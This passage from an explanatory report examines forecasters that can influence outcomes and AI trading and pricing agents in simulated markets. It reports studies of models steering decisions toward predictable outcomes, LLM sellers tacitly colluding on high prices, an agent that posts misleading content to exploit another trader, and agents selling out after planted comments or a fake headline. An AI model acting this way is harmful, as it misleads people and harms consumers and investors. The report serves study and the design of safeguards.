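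A forecaster may also be able to choose between accurate forecasts. In the earlier example of a company with two accurate credit ratings, one led to a 2% chance of default and the other to 20%. Squared error rewards the agency for choosing 2%, because the outcome is then easier to predict. The exponential rule, applied to the chance of default, gives a better score for 20%, so although it would make the agency honest, it would also reward it for driving the company towards default.

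Researchers have proposed other remedies that change how the forecaster is judged:

- **Score only forecasts that nobody uses.** Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, suggested hiding some of a system's forecasts at random and rewarding it only for those. It cannot then gain from influencing people. But the system learns to predict what happens when nobody acts on its forecast, which is also all that passive data can show.
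- **Treat the outcomes as given.** Oesterheld and colleagues showed that if the forecaster's updates ignore its effect on outcomes, as in ordinary retraining, it has an incentive to make a correct forecast. This does not determine which one it will make if there are several.
- **Score forecasters against each other.** Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, studied a decision-maker who asks what each possible action would lead to. A forecaster judged on accuracy alone has a reason to push the decision towards the most predictable action. If each forecaster's score is its advantage over a rival, that reason disappears, because a more predictable outcome helps both equally.

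Suppose a shop must choose between a plain advertisement that would reliably bring in 100 customers and a bold one that would bring in anywhere from 80 to 180. A single forecaster could protect its accuracy by understating the bold one's results, so that the shop chose the more predictable plain one. Under Hudson's method, a rival could beat that forecaster by giving the true figures. Hudson found that the method improved both forecasts and decisions in a small simulated environment, and could remove manipulation that a system had already learned. But it depends on the forecasters competing, and two copies of one model might make the same errors or learn to cooperate.

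### Side effects of minimising performative risk

The performative optimum is the recommended target in much of the theory of performative prediction. Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, examined how aiming for it changes the forecasts and affects the people subject to them. They compared a forecaster who minimises performative risk with a naive one who repeats the last observed average.

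Their examples include drug trials, where good publicity can improve the results through the placebo effect. Suppose a drug helps 70% of patients when published forecasts have no effect. Their formulas give these results for different response slopes:

| Response slope b | Forecaster | Forecast | Patients helped | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Naive | 70% | 70% | 0.210 |
| 0.2 | Minimises performative risk | 76.7% | 71.3% | 0.207 |
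| 0.4 | Naive | 70% | 70% | 0.210 |
| 0.4 | Minimises performative risk | 100% | 82% | 0.180 |
| −0.2 | Naive | 70% | 62% | 0.242 |
| −0.2 | Minimises performative risk | 61.4% | 63.7% | 0.232 |

When b is 0.2, the second forecaster overstates the drug's success rate by more than five percentage points to reduce the loss by about 1%. When b is 0.4, it predicts that the drug will always work. More patients recover, but the 18% who don't have been misled. If the outcome were default on a loan instead of recovery, the same calculation would raise the default rate from 70% to 82%. The loss is the same in both cases because it measures only how predictable the outcomes are.

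In this example, minimising performative risk does less harm than the naive method when the forecast is self-negating. The forecast is closer to the truth, and the outcome moves less from where it would otherwise have been. Tsoy and colleagues found that even with negative feedback, minimising performative risk can have larger side effects than the naive method if the forecaster updates its model quickly and people respond strongly.

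The forecaster's time horizon also affects what it publishes. Suppose people react only after a delay, so today's forecast affects tomorrow's outcomes but not today's. With b at 0.2 and the drug's success rate starting at 70%, a forecaster that minimizes only today's loss publishes 70%. One that also counts tomorrow's loss, at 95% of the weight of today's, publishes about 74%. The higher forecast is less accurate today but makes tomorrow's outcomes more predictable.

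This is the same incentive that Krueger and colleagues tried to remove, but here it comes from the stated objective rather than an accident of training. A company could avoid it by judging each forecast only on outcomes that the forecast could not have affected, though its loss would be higher later. It could also keep the longer horizon and limit how far its forecasts may differ from the outcomes it expects. In the first example in the table, requiring the forecast to match the expected outcome would return it to 70% and raise the loss by less than 0.003.

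## AI agents acting in markets in large numbers

Most of the systems described so far do one job, such as valuing homes or setting fares. An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, so one agent might read the news, decide what a share is worth and place the order. Most of the agents in this section run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can follow written instructions. The claim that capable agents will make market feedback stronger combines three separate claims:

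- **Scale:** agents will control more money and more decisions. For this to matter, they must handle a large share of the trading in some market, and act without a person checking each decision.
- **Similarity:** many agents built on a few models will act alike. To move a price, they must make the same choice at about the same time, when few other traders are willing to take the other side.
- **Exploitation:** agents will be able to model their own effect on a market and profit from it. They need an effect large enough to be worth using, a way to learn its size, and competitors who do not remove the profit.

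Any of these can be true without the others. For example, agents could manage a great deal of money and disagree as much as human investors do, and a single agent could manipulate a small market where no other agents trade.

### How much agents control

Robinhood, an American broker used mainly by small investors, began letting customers connect their own AI agents in May 2026. By late September, more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents, and agents were using the broker's tools almost 30 million times a day, according to Robinhood (2026). That is about 200 uses per account a day, but looking up a price counts as a use, so the figure is a poor measure of how often agents trade.

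On 29 September Robinhood announced agents built into its own app. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that customers can choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models. *睡着觉也能炒股？* (卜), a Chinese report on the launch, lists GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.8. It puts the number of Robinhood customers at about 29 million, so the 150,000 early accounts belonged to about 0.5% of them. An agent can spend only the money in its own account, and the customer has to approve each trade unless they turn that setting off.

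Even a small fraction of customers could affect a small market. Suppose the 150,000 accounts held a total of $300 million, or $2,000 each, and the agents put 5% of that into the same share on one day. If investors normally trade $15 billion of the share a day, the square-root law, with the constant estimated for Tokyo, predicts that the $15 million would move its price by less than 3% of a normal day's move. If they normally trade $150 million a day, the figure rises to about 27%. Agents are therefore likely to matter in thinly traded shares long before they matter in the largest ones.

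Companies have also begun to use language models for pricing. A 2026 update to *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports that several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have adopted generative AI pricing tools, as has Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace. Whether these tools count as agents depends on how far they set prices without staff.

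Researchers know little about how agents affect real prices. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (November 2026), a survey of research on language-model traders, found no study that applied a standard measure of herding to live trading by agents, and none that recorded coordination between different firms' agents in a live market. The experiments below all use simulated markets.

### Why similarity matters more than numbers

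If agents make unrelated decisions, most of their orders cancel out. Suppose each of N agents is equally likely to buy or sell $1,000 of a share, and let ρ (rho) be the correlation between any two agents' orders, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The typical size of the net order is then

$1,000 × √(N + N(N − 1)ρ).

| Correlation ρ | Net order, 100 agents | Net order, 10,000 agents |
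|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| 0.1 | $33,000 | $3.2 million |
| 0.5 | $71,000 | $7.1 million |

If the number of agents increases 100-fold, their net order grows only 10-fold when their orders are unrelated, but almost 100-fold when their orders are even slightly correlated. With 10,000 agents, a correlation of 0.5 produces a net order 71 times as large as a correlation of zero. Under the square-root law of price impact, the larger order would move the price about eight times as far.

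Ross, So and colleagues (2026) measured the correlation between different language models' trading orders in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They gave seven models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied in the gap between the share's price and its true value, the recent trend, the volatility and analysts' views. They removed the part of each model's order explained by the gap between price and value, then compared what was left.

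The remainders were correlated across models, so Ross and colleagues estimate that averaging many models can't reduce the variance of the remainder below about half that of a single model. If the models were independent, averaging would reduce it almost to zero. More capable models were more alike, and sharing a developer made no significant difference, so two strong models from different companies could resemble each other more than two weak ones from the same company.

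The result is less certain than it looks, because the 21 pairs come from only seven models, and one unusual model affects six of them. The remainder also isn't necessarily error, since two models that both trade less when volatility is high may both be right. The experiment shows that capable models respond alike to the same information, which can help or harm a market depending on the information.

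### Accurate and misleading information

Ross and colleagues tested both cases in a simulated market for one share. Its true value jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. Some traders were copies of one language model, and the rest bought and sold at random. As the proportion of model traders rose, the price followed the true value more closely. This held for all three models tested: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite.

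Gemini kept the price closest to the true value because it traded most aggressively, ordering about 1.5 shares for every dollar of mispricing, compared with 1.15 for Sonnet. That advantage depends on how easily orders move the price. If every trader is an agent and none runs out of cash or shares, the price rule in the simulation implies

new gap = (1 − price response × shares ordered per dollar) × old gap,

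where the price response is the number of dollars the price moves when the average trader buys one share. With a price response of 0.5, Gemini leaves 24% of the gap after each round and Sonnet leaves 42%. With a response of 1.5, Sonnet overshoots but still shrinks the gap by about a quarter each round, while Gemini overshoots by so much that the gap grows. An agent that steadies a busy market could therefore destabilise a thinly traded one, even if it knows the true value.

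The researchers then showed every agent eight comments per round, all claiming that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high and that agents should trade on a lower one. An agent that believes this will sell a $100 share that is really worth $120. When agents were the only traders, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. Only 42% of Sonnet's orders pushed the price in the right direction.

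This was a severe test, because the comments were unanimous, constant and included an instruction. When the comments were mixed and general, the agents still improved prices. But a single false story can be enough to make agents sell. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, gave GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash shares in a company and then one fake headline, and all three sold their entire holding. They also sold after reading the false press release that cut the market value of the American technology company Emulex by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000.

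Human investors fell for the Emulex hoax too, but agents may differ in how many would react at once. When Wang and Saxena put 400 agents with this weakness into a simulated market, one fake headline caused a crash in every run. Each agent sold its whole holding in one order, and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle. Agents also did harm without an attacker. In a simulated crash like that of 2010, 400 agents whose model sold when prices fell deepened the drop from 9.2% to 17.3%. The effect of 400 agents depends on the size of the simulated market, so the number doesn't indicate how many would endanger a real one.

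US Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) reported a more reassuring result in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. They repeated classic laboratory studies of herding, in which each participant has some private information and can also see what others have done. Language models relied mostly on their private information and copied others less than people do, although explicit guidance could lead them to herd when herding was the best choice.

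These findings are compatible, because agents can act alike without copying one another. They will place the same orders if they reason in the same way from the same headline. Hansen and Lee's result is therefore evidence against bubbles caused by investors following the crowd, but not against simultaneous selling on shared news.

Users' instructions can also make agents differ. *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) found that GPT-4o agents kept to whatever strategy they were given, even when it lost money. An agent told to look for undervalued shares traded differently from one told to follow trends, although both had the same information. Customers who write their own strategies will probably produce more variety than experiments in which every agent has the same instructions, but that variety disappears if thousands of customers copy a popular strategy.

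### Bubbles in markets of language models

In Lopez-Lira's simulated market, eight GPT-4o agents traded a share that paid an average dividend of $1.40 per round while cash earned 5%, so the share was worth 1.40/0.05 = $28. When trading started at $14, the price climbed towards $28. When trading started at $56, the price stayed far above $28 for all 15 rounds. This could mean that GPT-4o corrects low prices better than high ones, but the set-up also favoured high prices. Two of the eight agents had instructions to be optimistic and none to be pessimistic, and no agent could bet against the share by selling borrowed shares.

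Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 models, including GPT-5 Mini, o3 and Gemini 3 Flash, in a market that economists had already used with people. Six participants forecast the next price for 50 periods, and the current price is

price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05.

The share is worth 60, which is also the only constant forecast that proves correct when all participants make it. The response slope is 20/21, as in the earlier rising-response experiment, so a shared mistake again reduces participants' rewards only slightly. If all six participants keep forecasting 120, twice the true value, the price is about 117 and each earns 83% of the maximum reward.

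With some models, including some of the most advanced, the price settled at 60. Others produced bubbles, defined as a price above 300 for at least three periods. Markets with the same mixture of models sometimes settled and sometimes formed repeated bubbles, even when most of those models did not form bubbles on their own.

The advanced models contributed to this by adapting to the other participants. They forecast the true value in a market of their own kind, but began to follow trends when placed among trend followers. This is because the reward depends on how closely a forecast matches the market price. If five participants keep forecasting 120 and the sixth forecasts 60, the price is about 108 and the sixth earns nothing. The sixth earns the most by forecasting about 117, which also raises the price to 117. Adapting this way makes each agent's forecast more accurate but moves the market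 price further from the true value.

Experiments have given mixed results on whether AI agents make a market steadier than people do. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Trading* that language models used less varied strategies than people and didn't reliably produce the large bubbles that people form in the same market. But *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) reports that in double auctions, where buyers and sellers both name prices, markets of language models approached the competitive price less well than human markets did.

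### Traders that learn to hold back

An agent that understands its own effect on prices can use that knowledge just to lower its trading costs, as in the Almgren and Chriss method. The worry is that agents will use it at the expense of everyone else.

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates informed traders that learn by trial and error in a market based on Kyle's model. The traders came to earn more than they would have under competition, without any agreement, communication or intent.

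The earlier example of the insider shows what they have to gain. Suppose two traders, instead of one, know that the $50 share is really worth $52, and every 1,000 shares bought still raise the price by 10 cents. Leaving out the other traders and keeping the price response fixed, the possibilities include these:

| Behaviour | Shares each buys | Price | Profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 6,667 | $51.33 | $4,444 |
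| Both hold back | 5,000 | $51.00 | $5,000 |
| Only one holds back | 7,500 and 5,000 | $51.25 | $5,625 and $3,750 |

Both traders earn more if they both hold back, but each is tempted to buy more. Dou and colleagues found two ways in which learning traders come to hold back. They may respond to an unusual price by trading heavily for a time, which punishes whoever caused it. They may instead hold back because they learn badly. A trader that has had bad luck with large orders may stop placing them and so never discover that they are profitable. In both cases the price reflects less of what the traders know. In the example, it rises to $51.00 instead of $51.33, although the share is worth $52.

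Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, which the Wharton paper says is absent. This objection to the word "collusion" is fair and matters in law, but it doesn't contradict the findings of extra profits and less accurate prices. A more practical doubt is that trial-and-error learning is slow, as it was for the simulated sellers in Calvano and colleagues' study.

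### Sellers that fear a price war

Language models avoid that delay because they start with general knowledge about markets. Fish and colleagues had pairs of models set prices in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. In each period, a model received its costs, all prices and its own sales from the last 100 periods, its earlier notes, and an instruction to maximise long-run profit. It was not told that its competitor was a computer, and it could communicate only through its prices.

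GPT-4 reached high prices within 300 periods, a tiny fraction of the time the trial-and-error sellers needed. On the paper's scale, the competitive price is 1.47 and the price that maximises joint profit is 1.92. GPT-4's prices averaged 1.69 when its instructions included the advice that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. Prices were higher still, and profits came close to the maximum, when the instructions only repeated the importance of profit.

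To find out why, the researchers replaced some models' notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars and reran the simulation from that point. Prices then rose substantially, so expecting retaliation is at least part of the cause. That expectation had some basis, since the models tended to follow a rival's price cut with cuts of their own for several periods. In effect, each model predicted how its price would change its competitor's and chose accordingly.

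In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that had led to the highest prices. The average price was 1.79 and the average profit was 27.2, compared with profits of 22.3 under competition and 33.8 for a monopoly. The sellers therefore obtained about 43% of the possible gain over competition, while GPT-4 had come close to obtaining all of it. This result doesn't support the idea that more capable models collude more, but it isn't clear evidence that they collude less, because the newer models also used a different kind of memory. Robinhood now offers models that are newer than those tested.

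Competition between sellers who choose their models' instructions might weaken this effect. When a model with the profit-focused instructions competed with one whose instructions mentioned undercutting, the second model charged less and earned more. This gives companies a reason to choose instructions that favour lower prices. However, both sellers still earned more than they would have under full competition.

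### Agents that mislead other agents

An agent can also exploit its effect on a market more directly, by changing what others believe. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes an experiment in which a learning trader controlled a language model that posted on a simulated social network. The trader learned to mislead another trader who followed public sentiment, and its profit rose by about 50%. A manipulator can gain more from such posts when more agents react to them.

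If many shopping agents favour, say, the first product in a list, websites and sellers can profit by arranging their offers to exploit that preference. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites work by Affonso in which platforms and sellers separately learn such strategies and harm consumers without any agreement between them. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is an open simulated market for studying these problems. Agents for customers and businesses search, negotiate and trade in it using invented data, and researchers can measure how much the customers gain and how easily others manipulate their agents.

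These experiments all make the agent's effect easier to learn than it would be in practice, because the rules stay fixed, there are few competitors, and mistakes have no real consequences. In a real market, an agent would have to vary its actions to measure how strongly the market responds to them, and that response would be hidden by price changes hundreds of times larger. Exploitation is therefore most plausible where one agent's effect is large and visible, such as in a market with two sellers or a small group of easily influenced traders.

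### Official warnings

Officials have mainly warned that agents may act alike. In June 2026 Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that autonomous trading agents could amplify volatility if they reacted in unison and might require new regulation (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). Days later, Computer Weekly reported that the Bank was considering ways to shut down such trading in an emergency (*Bank of England explores trading 'kill switches' to contain AI meltdowns*, 2026).

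Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reports that the Bank returned to the subject in November, when Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, also warned of collusion and of a threat to liquidity, the ease with which traders can find someone to deal with. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Committee's own assessment that month considered agents at different institutions that respond to similar information or to one another. These warnings concern what could happen as use grows and do not report any damage so far.

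Wang and Saxena report that Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC chair 13 questions in June 2026 about herding and correlated trading by agents at registered brokers. Competition officials have focused on responsibility. Daniel Glad of the Justice Department said that "'The model did it' is not compliance," as quoted by Fish and colleagues.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides the failures of interacting AI systems in general into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Two language models that set high prices are an example of collusion, while agents that rush to sell before one another are in conflict. The distinction matters for policy because better communication between agents might calm a rush to sell but would make it easier to keep prices high. The report also lists factors that raise the risk, including selection pressures,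 which can favor agents that steer a market even when nobody intends it.

### The case for calm

One argument against worrying about AI agents is that they forecast better than the people they replace, so prices will be more accurate. Ross and colleagues' first simulation supports this, as do Hansen and Lee's results on herding. The benefit depends on the information being mostly right and the market being deep enough to absorb aggressive trading. Both conditions usually hold for large company shares on an ordinary day, but the danger arises when either one fails.

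Existing market rules apply to AI agents too. American exchanges pause trading in a share when its price moves too far too fast, and brokers can limit what a customer holds. But in 300 runs of Wang and Saxena's fake-headline test, the standard pause for large shares never started, possibly because the real rule requires the price to stay at its limit for 15 seconds and the agents' selling was over quickly. The crashes disappeared when the researchers added either an automatic halt that didn't wait for a language model or fixed loss limits that the model couldn't control. The existing rules therefore seem sound in principle, but their timing may need to change.

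Private developers may not have added such controls. Wang and Saxena examined 15 published designs for trading agents. Seven had public code, and none of those seven enforced a loss limit or position limit outside the language model. These are academic designs. A broker would have to modify them before using them with real money, and the broker's own limits would still apply.

The last argument against expecting agents to disrupt large markets is that adoption is slow. At Robinhood, 0.5% of customers opened agent accounts in about four months, and by default a person still approves each trade. This is a good reason not to expect disruption soon, but a weaker reason to rule it out a few years from now. An agent built into the app takes far less effort to set up than one that customers must connect themselves, and customers can turn off approval by changing one setting.

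### Which safeguard answers which claim

Proposed safeguards often address only one of the three claims, so a regulator worried about similarity could adopt a rule that limits scale and see little benefit.

| Safeguard | Claim it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on each agent's holdings or losses | Scale | The total across all agents can still be large |
| Human approval of trades | Scale | People may approve without checking |
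| Staggered deployment | Similarity | Agents already in use can still act alike |
| A variety of models | Similarity | Capable models may agree anyway |
| Halts outside the model | Similarity | Halted agents cannot buy either |
| Identifying agents' orders | Measures scale and similarity | Does not change behaviour by itself |
| Testing in simulated markets | Exploitation | Results depend on instructions and rivals |

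Exposure limits work best when they count agents together. A $10,000 limit on each of 150,000 accounts still allows $1.5 billion of identical orders. A broker could instead cap the total that agents running on the same model may trade in one share each hour, which would also address the risk of similar agents trading alike. Fixed loss limits can themselves trigger a wave of selling, as portfolio insurance did in 1987, if every agent must sell after losing 10%. A limit that stops an agent from trading without forcing it to sell avoids this.

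**Staggered deployment** means giving a new model to some users before others, which prevents thousands of agents from changing their behaviour on the same day. If a broker chooses the early users at random, it can also compare their orders with everyone else's to find out how the new model trades. To measure the effect on prices, the broker would have to vary the model's use across shares or over time, because both groups of users face the same market price.

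Using different models is the most intuitive way to make agents behave less alike, but the evidence that it works is weak. In Ross and colleagues' panel, even a large number of models was equivalent to only about two independent ones. Wang and Saxena cite a prediction-market study in which ten language-model forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. This may be because, in Ross and colleagues' theory, mixing models removes the habits that each family of models shares, but not reactions to news and circumstances that all agents share. Ross and colleagues didn't test a market with several models. Saxena and colleagues did, and some mixtures produced bubbles. Varying the agents' sources of information or the timing of their decisions might help more than using models from different developers.

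**Agent identification** would label each order placed by an agent and identify the model the agent used. Regulators could then calculate agents' share of trading and the correlation between their orders, which no outsider can do now. The labels should probably be visible only to regulators, because other traders could use them to learn more easily how a popular model reacts to news and trade before it does.

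Kill switches stop agents quickly, but some of those agents may be buyers. In the 2010 crash, prices fell further as buyers withdrew. A switch that blocks only new sales, or slows orders instead of stopping them, would preserve more of the buying but contain a malfunction less completely.

Tests for exploitation have to examine what agents do, because their instructions are a poor guide. Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 sellers that early profit is better than late profit, which in economic theory makes collusion harder to sustain. The average price hardly changed, from 1.689 to 1.685, and the sellers' notes mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often. A regulator who read those instructions would find nothing wrong. The price-cut test described earlier for pricing software would be more informative, if it used the same model, memory and instructions as the company.
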